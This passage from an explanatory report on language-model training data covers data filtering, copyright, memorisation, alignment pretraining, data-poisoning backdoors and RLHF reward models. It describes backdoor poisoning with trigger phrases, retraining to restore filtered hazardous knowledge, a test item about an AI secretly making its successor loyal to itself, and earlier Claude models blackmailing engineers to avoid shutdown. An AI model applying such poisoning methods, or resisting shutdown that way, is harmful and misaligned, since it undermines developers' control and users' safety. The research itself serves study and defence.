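Here Θᵢ are the parameters of the model trained on dataset i, and αᵢ is that dataset's weight in the mixture. The merged model approximates one trained on the mixture itself, as long as the extra training changes the parameters only slightly. To check this, the team trained 96 models on real mixtures and compared the rankings. Merging seven models, each trained on 30 billion tokens, predicted the ranking about as well as 112 small trial runs that used more than six times as many tokens in total.

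### What code, scientific papers and books add

Code teaches a model to program, and developers also value it as practice in following long chains of exact steps. JD.com takes code from The Stack v2, a public collection, and directly from the hosting site GitHub. Its cleaning rules check for automatically generated files, very long lines and code that does not parse. A language model then scores each file in a sample ten times, and JD.com uses the lowest score. A smaller model, trained to imitate these scores, rates the remaining files. For long examples, JD.com joins the files of one project. In about half of these examples, each file comes after the ones it depends on, and in the others the order is random.

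Scientific papers and other PDFs contain specialist knowledge that ordinary web pages often lack. They are harder to process because a PDF records where characters go on a page but may not record their reading order. JD.com collected tens of millions of PDFs on science, medicine, law and other subjects, and used text recognition software to recover their formulas and tables. It then split the text at paragraph breaks into pieces of about 4,096 tokens.

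Books offer long, edited text on a single subject. Published experiments rarely isolate the effect of books, because they tend to add them together with encyclopedias and papers. The best evidence of their value may be the effort developers have put into getting them. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

### DeepSeek-V4's corpus

DeepSeek used all of these kinds of source except perhaps books, which its report does not mention by name. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, over eight times the size of the filtered DCLM dataset. The team built on the data for the company's previous generation of models and devoted a larger share of its effort to long documents, especially scientific papers and technical reports. It also gathered more text in languages other than English and Chinese to cover less common knowledge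 from different cultures, and removed web pages that software had mass-produced from templates, partly to lower the risk of model collapse.

Long documents give DeepSeek-V4 practice in connecting distant passages. A long report, for example, may define a term at the beginning and use it again 200 pages later. The model can take in a million tokens at once, enough for more than 800 average pages from DCLM-Pool, but joining 800 unrelated pages would provide little of this practice. DeepSeek started training with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million. When a sequence holds several documents, the model processes each one without access to the others.

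DeepSeek does not publish the share of text it discarded, but it does report results for two models of different sizes that apparently trained on the same corpus. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as the full model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but trained on almost as much text. Before post-training, Flash scored 30.1 on Simple-QA Verified, a test of obscure facts, and Pro scored 55.2. A larger model evidently retains much more of the same text, so it might also be able to use text that developers discard.

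### The case against filtering

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues tested which data gives the lowest loss when a developer can make the model as large and train it for as long as necessary. Earlier researchers had mostly asked which data is best for a fixed amount of computation.

They began with a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool and applied five filters to it:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
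|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb, a full set of cleaning rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline, the rules plus duplicate removal and the quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They then trained models on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the data as often as needed. The models had between 15 million and 1 billion parameters, and later experiments went up to 7 billion. The researchers measured the loss on three collections of clean text, so that a model would not score better just because it had learned to predict junk.

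For the 15-million-parameter model, unfiltered text remained worse than text from the four looser filters however long the training lasted. From 330 million parameters upwards, it eventually beat text from all five filters, and it did so sooner with larger models. The filtered sets gave better results at first, but they contained less to learn, and each repetition helped less. DCLM-Baseline had so few tokens left that the comparison might seem unfair, so Mohri and colleagues repeated it with 100 million tokens filtered in the same way, and the unfiltered text still did better.

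The researchers also deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters arranged like words and additional web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds harmed the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, the model trained with random strings did nearly as well as one trained without junk, and shuffled pages improved the model after about 11 billion tokens of training. The exception was the largest dose, eight times as much shuffled text as real text. The model given that dose had not caught up after 100 billion tokens. Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris" in a scrambled sentence about the capital of France.

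A simple mathematical model suggests why size matters. Suppose that a linear model has to learn several unrelated patterns, some useful and some junk, but has room for only r of them. Its lowest possible error is:

error = noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

The σ values are in descending order, and each measures how much one pattern contributes to the data. Junk does not harm a model with room for every pattern, but in a smaller model, a common junk pattern can displace a rarer useful one. Real language models are not linear, so this is only an illustration, but it fits the results.

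Falsehoods, however, compete directly with the truth, so enough pages placing Paris in Belgium would mislead a model of any size. Filtering helps if it removes a larger share of the false statements than of the true ones. For example, if 90% of the statements on some question are right, and a filter keeps 5% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, the share of right statements rises to 98%. A filter that kept 1% of both would only reduce the amount of text. Mohri and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, and it found at least ten times as many pages that supported the correct answer as pages that contradicted it. That is reassuring about astronomy and genetics, but less so about contested subjects such as politics or diets.

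### Whether filtering still pays today

As the collection grows, unfiltered text needs more training to outperform filtered text. With a billion-parameter model, it took about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to overtake RefinedWeb, but ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the data. Both estimates suggested that unfiltered text would overtake at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

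A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. Four passes through DCLM-Pool come to 960 trillion tokens, so 10³⁰ operations would be enough to train a model with about 170 trillion parameters on them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters per token, so by this estimate its pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the 10³⁰ threshold.

Anthropic's models are also far below it. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, a figure the company had previously kept secret. Anthropic clarified that this includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Because the figure covers only "most" of the models, the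 largest could have used more, as a reply to the post points out. Even a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimate that Mohri and colleagues use for the largest pretraining runs, would need 2,000 times as much compute. They cite a forecast of 10²⁹ for 2030, which would still be ten times too low.

The projection is uncertain because it extends a trend from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion and covers only RefinedWeb, not the stricter filters that developers now use. It may also underestimate the threshold because of duplicates. A small random sample contains few of them, but they made up most of the documents in Meituan's collection, so the unfiltered web offers much less new text than its size suggests. Mohri and colleagues doubt that duplicates would change their general conclusion. More efficient training methods, however, might lower the threshold.

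For now, filtering saves computation, which every developer is short of. But the experiments give developers a reason to loosen filters as models grow, and to distrust rules that discard unusual but informative pages. The experiments concern only what lowers the loss, so a developer may still want to remove private details or dangerous knowledge, even if a large model could learn a lot from them.

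### Permission to use the text

A website's robots.txt file lists which crawlers may visit which parts of the site. A newspaper can use it to refuse OpenAI's GPTBot and still admit search engines. Compliance is voluntary, so some sites also block crawlers by technical means. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year, robots.txt files had closed off 5% of the text in C4, and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Refusing a crawler does not remove pages from archives that already hold them.

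Other owners sell access. News Corp, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year.

American developers rely on fair use, an exception in copyright law, when they train on text without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than 7 million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

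Other judges have reasoned differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence that the company's models harmed the market for their books. He thought plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a court rejected fair use for a legal search tool that competed with the owner of the text, and an appeals court heard the case in December 2025. By the end of that year, no court had ruled on fair use in the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and no appeals court had settled the question for generative models.

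### How much text is left

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate from *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text. The 2024 paper predicted that developers would be training on the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens equal 7% to 17% of that estimate.

How much of the stock is usable depends on the filter. If a developer kept only 1.6% of it, as Li, Fang and colleagues did with DCLM-Pool, between 3 and 8 trillion tokens would remain. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion for a model with a trillion parameters, and many developers now use far more. They can make up the difference by loosening the filter or adding more languages, PDFs and code. They can also repeat the best text, although the benefit starts to fade after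 about four passes, or have models rewrite existing pages or generate new text.

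## How web text shapes what a model knows and how it behaves

A page can pass every filter and still have almost no effect on the model. Each batch of training changes the parameters only slightly, so a fact usually has to appear many times in the training data before the model can recall it. The pages that developers keep also influence the model's behaviour, because they describe how people, fictional characters and AI systems act.

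### How facts get in

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of repetition in training data. For each question in a trivia quiz, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Well-documented facts might be easier to answer for other reasons, so the team also deleted the relevant documents for some questions and trained a new model, which was less accurate on those questions.

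Storage grows with the number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. They measured it in bits. A birthplace chosen at random from 64 cities, for example, takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits to record. When a model had seen each fact about 1,000 times, its capacity came to roughly:

knowledge stored ≈ 2 bits × number of parameters

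At that rate, the birthplace takes up three parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated to be more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Junk text in the training data reduced it further, which Mohri and colleagues cite to support their finding that small models suffer most from junk. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) later measured a higher capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. They used random strings, which a model can only learn by rote, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

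Limited storage may explain why better training has done so little for small models' recall of obscure facts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared several models of about 7 billion parameters on PopQA, a quiz largely about little-known people and works, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Pretraining and mid-training tokens | PopQA | GSM8K |
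|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own baseline | 0.55 trillion | 11% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 18% | 27% |
| Olmo 3 7B | About 6 trillion | 11% | 86% |

These models differ in many ways besides the amount of text, so the table alone is weak evidence. But the performance gap between the two sizes of DeepSeek-V4 on obscure facts also suggests the same conclusion.

### Recent events and rarer languages

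A model's knowledge cut-off is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. The model knows less about events shortly before that date, because people keep writing about an event for years, so the newest events have the fewest documents. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) found that a model's effective cut-off often differs from the one its developer states. One reason is that new releases of Common Crawl contain many old copies of pages. A model may therefore recall an outdated version of an article even though its developer also collected the current one.

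Models do worse on every subject in languages with little text on the web. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on the same exam questions in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3% between well-represented and poorly represented languages. Some of that gap comes from trouble understanding the question rather than missing knowledge. A model may learn a fact from English pages and still fail to produce it in Swahili.

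### Memorised passages

With enough repetition, a model can learn the exact wording of a text as well as its content. Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave open models the start of passages from books and calculated the probability that each model would continue with the next 50 tokens exactly. For 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book, Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5). The model had memorised very little of most other books, probably because fewer copies and quotations of them circulate online.

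Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model trained on an ordinary web page. In *OLMo-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detection methods on Olmo 2, whose training data is public. They matched texts from that data with similar texts that were not in it. The best methods averaged 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. One of them compares the model's loss on a text with how far a standard program can compress it. That method scored 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on mid-training data, which included easily detected maths problems.

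Earlier tests often made it look easier than it is to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Some compared old Wikipedia pages with recent ones, for instance, so a method could succeed by recognising the age of the text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their two sets of texts, scores shifted by up to 0.42. So if a developer doesn't disclose which websites it crawled, a publisher has little chance of finding out whether its site was included by testing the model on a single article.

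### Removing dangerous knowledge

If a model learns facts from the documents that state them, a developer can try to keep it ignorant by removing those documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. Their stricter filter removed all of these, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A looser version used a small classifier to keep flagged but harmless documents in the mid-training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

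The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. Always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% right on WMDP-Bio, a common test of hazardous biology, so a good score doesn't necessarily show knowledge. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that scored each option separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

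O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge, as someone who downloads an open model might, by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. The models still resisted relearning it, whereas safeguards added in post-training typically fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text undid one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. The same kind of training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

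This resistance has limits. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could do much more of it. The team argues that good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the creators of the WMDP tests and datasets reported spending more than $200,000 on them. Filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as might happen when an agent searches the web. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together.

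The experiment tested only one size of model. Larger models can learn from rarer text, so the few documents that escape a filter might affect a leading model more. Adding false biology to the training data failed to suppress the real knowledge and often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps by making them familiar with the vocabulary.

Deleting knowledge also takes it away from legitimate researchers. In July 2026, Anthropic described an alternative that confines dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, to separate modules inside a model. The developer can switch these modules on or off.

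Filtering has worked less well for changing how a model behaves than for limiting what it knows. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge such as laboratory methods because such knowledge is precise and appears in few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Some exposure to bad behaviour may also help a model recognise what to avoid.

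### Text about AI and the conduct of models

Web text contains a lot about AI, from films about murderous computers to research on how models might deceive their developers. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same general mixture of 550 billion tokens. One model's data included the usual amount of text about AI, and another's included almost none. For the other two, the team added generated documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

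The test consisted of questions with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action in 2,671 such questions:

| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, told it is an AI assistant |
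|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 35% | 41% |
| Almost none | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 27% | 27% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 13% | 12% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Before post-training, the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions with no matching documents, which suggests the model hadn't only learned the answers from the thousands of documents the team had written about each of these situations. The documents had to be fairly direct; stories with kind AI characters had much less effect. Adding the documents also lowered the average score on seven benchmarks of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

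Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training on Olmo 3's data. The good documents made a difference of about 36 points before post-training. Afterwards, the difference was 22 points without a system prompt and 29 points with one that called the model an AI assistant, so between 60% and 80% of the effect remained. But post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, so little of it addressed the kind of choice in the test. The finished version of Olmo 3 7B, which was trained on none of the special documents, chose the bad action only 14% to 15% of the time, so ordinary training can apparently achieve almost the same result without them.

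The strangest result is that, after post-training, the model given bad examples behaved better than the one given ordinary text. One explanation is that the documents made the relevant ideas more familiar, so post-training could act on them more easily. Timing also mattered. When the team added the bad examples only during or after mid-training, the rate after post-training was about 45%, well above the ordinary model's 35%.

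OpenAI followed up this work in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). In most of its settings, documents about bad AI improved behaviour about as much as documents about good AI, which fits the idea that familiarity matters more than example. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects in OpenAI's experiments tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and that there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests of chat and agents.

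Anthropic's researchers have had better results with documents that discuss the principles a model should follow. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on different sets of documents, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addressed the behavior of earlier Claude models, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, improved Claude's conduct as an agent in situations outside the training data, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning.

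It is unclear how early such text needs to appear. Tice and colleagues found that half a billion tokens of good examples, added after mid-training, worked nearly as well as ten times as many spread throughout training. After post-training, the rates of bad choices were 15% and 13%, respectively. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments based on a constitution into about 10% of pretraining documents. Here, however, models that saw the comments from the start followed the constitution better than models that saw them only at the end. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, which also trained on five times as much text. Late comments worked just as well for resisting attempts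 to trick the model into harmful answers.

The tests may explain the difference. Documents that closely resemble the test questions can probably have their effect late in training, while broader values may take longer to learn. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when the post-training examples did not match the character the comments had established.

### Poisoned documents

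An attacker can use the web to give a model a behaviour its developer never wanted. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger phrase. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tried to make models produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

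The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. At every size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its data. Larger models train on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

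The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a leading model. The researchers put their documents straight into the training data. A real attacker's pages would first have to pass the developer's filters, which would probably reject pages full of random tokens. If poisoned pages survived at the 1.6% rate of the DCLM pipeline, an attacker would need to publish about 16,000 to get 250 through, although a careful attacker would design pages to pass. DeepSeek-V4 also trained on more than 100 times as much text as the largest model in the experiment.

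The team also did not test whether these backdoors survive post-training, and it describes earlier evidence as inconclusive. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened slowly during further training on clean text.

### Whether later training overwrites pretraining

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strong claim that post-training can only bring out abilities a model already has. Olmo 3's MMLU scores stayed steady throughout post-training, which fits this view as far as broad knowledge is concerned. So does the difficulty of teaching dangerous biology to a model pretrained on filtered data. But fine-tuning can teach new rules. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which a model assigns trading runs to crews under a charter. A model that had never seen the charter learned to follow the rules covered by its fine-tuning examples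 just as well as one trained on extensive text about it. It still needed the general ability to read and compare, which presumably came from pretraining.

A model's behaviour is easier to overwrite. In the main experiment, the team gave models of up to 110 billion parameters documents about one of two kinds of dispatcher. One followed a charter that favours qualified crews that have had little work and never mentions cost, while the other chose the cheapest crew. The team then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the approaches later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if its documents had been about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if they had been about saving money.

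The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite approach. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the money-saving model's from 92% to 46%. The earlier documents, which totalled 190 million tokens, determined each model's behaviour only when the fine-tuning data did not favour either approach.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. For two charter rules that never came up in fine-tuning, reading about the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the documents described those rules without worked examples. Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a test without written reasoning, the charter model's advantage over a model that had not read about the charter fell from 34% after fine-tuning to 8% after reinforcement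 learning. The setting was artificial, and the team ran most versions only once, but the effect of a few conflicting examples appeared in models of several sizes.

Other evidence suggests that post-training can change behaviour broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on realistic scenarios, rewarding beneficial traits. Behaviour improved across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data. But *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, though the average difference was small.

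A model can learn new behaviour and keep its old knowledge. After the 164 conflicting examples, the charter model in the experiment by Baines and colleagues usually chose the cheapest crew, but it could still recite the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit. In conversation it was nearly indistinguishable from the model that followed the charter.

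## Paid raters and writers: examples, comparisons and reward models

A few hundred examples in post-training can change a model's behavior even after it has been trained on millions of tokens that encourage the opposite, so the people who write and judge examples have more influence than the amount they produce suggests. Most of them work for outside vendors, and the leading companies publish little about their tasks. The fullest account from a leading company predates ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

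### One task, from instructions to answers

OpenAI hired about 40 people through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants first took a test in which they flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers at least about 75% of the time. It gave the people it hired written instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

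Suppose one of these workers receives an invented prompt: "Wind causes the tides. How do I explain that to my daughter?" In the first kind of task, the worker writes the answer the model should give, perhaps a friendly correction and a simple explanation of the moon's pull. OpenAI had workers answer about 13,000 prompts, some from the workers themselves and some from customers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers.

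In the second kind of task, a model writes four to nine answers to the prompt. The worker scores each answer from 1 to 7, notes specific faults, such as invented facts or harmful advice, and then ranks the answers. Ranking saves time because one ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and one ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for these rankings.

To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person rank each set of answers, so it depended heavily on the screening test for quality. Vendors also check people while they work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the American union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, quotes a worker at the vendor Telus, which grades staff every week on quality-control tasks. Another vendor, GlobalLogic, expected 97% accuracy, according to one of its workers. Accuracy is hard to define when two reasonable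 people can prefer different answers. A former worker on the platform Outlier also complained that reviewers without the relevant expertise marked down specialists' work.

### Fitting the reward model

A ranking covers only the answers that the worker saw. The reward model extends those judgements to new answers by giving each one a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula converts two of these scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b:

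P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If a is the answer that the rater really preferred, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

In the tides example, answer a corrects the parent and answer b explains how wind causes tides. The rater prefers a, but the untrained reward model happens to score b higher. With invented scores, training might go like this:

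| | r(a) | r(b) | P(a preferred to b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| After some training | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Later | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The push on the two scores is proportional to 1 − P, which falls from 0.62 in the first row to 0.14 in the last, so the reward model learns most from choices it failed to predict.

When raters disagree, the loss is lowest when the score difference matches the split. If three out of four prefer answer a, the best difference is log 3, or about 1.1. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the workers' written answers averaged zero.

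OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for its largest language model, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable. The smaller reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs of answers together, because each answer then appeared in several separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same update.

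### Training the language model against the scores

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answers about 31,000 customer prompts that have no human labels, and the reward model scores its answers. A reward model is only an approximation of the raters, though, and a language model can find strange answers that it scores too highly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model:

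total reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π is the probability that the current model gives that answer, and π₀ is the same probability for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If training has made every token of a 100-token answer 65% more probable, the logarithm is about 50 and the penalty is 1.0. The change is then worthwhile only if the answer scores at least one point higher than the alternatives. Some of OpenAI's runs also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on several standard language tests.

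Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer as β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) and puts that score into the Bradley-Terry loss, so each pair adjusts the language model itself. DPO is simpler and takes less compute because the language model doesn't have to write new attempts. Olmo 3's preference training used it.

Raters preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model almost certainly didn't contain more knowledge, so the raters must have been responding mostly to how it used the knowledge it had. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT also made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. For the largest model, fine-tuning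 and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Disagreement between raters

OpenAI's workers agreed with each other about 73% of the time on which answer was better. If every pair of answers had been equally difficult to judge, that would mean about 84% of workers chose the more popular one. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the answer with the higher score instead of reproducing this split, so a minority preference among raters can almost disappear from the model's behaviour.

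Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the particular workers they used. They divided the workers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. Other workers, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. But they came from the same vendors, so their preference is little evidence of how other populations would have judged the answers.

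Nineteen of the workers answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. More than 96% of the training data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, which their own instructions had helped shape, rather than with human values in general.

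The raters' dialect might also affect the model's vocabulary. In 2024, the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT overused "delve" because some of its raters were African and the word is common in Nigerian business English. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the data needed to check it.

### How instructions, length and tone affect the model

InstructGPT often hedged when a plain answer would have done. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed, it listed reasons why the outcome was hard to predict. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their own instruction to workers to reward admissions of uncertainty. Workers may have favoured cautious answers in general, and the reward model could then have learned to score such answers higher.

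OpenAI also changed its instructions between training and testing. Workers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. One result of the training priority was that the model usually obeyed even when it shouldn't have. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

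Raters also tend to prefer longer answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning can greatly amplify this bias. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the reward model should score the longer one higher by log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. That bonus is small, but the language model can get it on almost every prompt by writing more.

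Length bias is hard to remove because some questions need a long answer. Two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall. On prompts where raters had good reason to want more detail, it failed more than twice as often. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that if a developer corrects only for length, the model may learn to raise its reward through related features instead, most likely by agreeing with the user and sounding confident. So raters can push a model towards either hedging or overconfidence, depending on their instructions and on what else the reward model has learned.

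Reward models can have stronger biases than the people they imitate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four open reward models with human judges on answers altered to include a particular feature. The reward models favored jargon and vague statements much more than the human judges did, but favored agreeable answers about as much.

### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. That finding alone doesn't show that raters reward flattery, because agreeing with the user is often right.

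Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, mostly from Meta, tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using three collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset from 2022, paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, the votes came from unpaid users of a public website. In Community Alignment, a dataset about differing values, annotators in five countries made the choices. A language model then judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it.

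The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

| Pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

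Much of the preference for agreement therefore involves claims that deserve agreement. The 23.4% in the last row is worrying, though some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs. The contrast with Community Alignment suggests that the bias depends on who judges and what they think their job is. A visitor to Chatbot Arena can vote for the answer they like, whereas an annotator for a study of values may think harder about whether the answer is fair to others.

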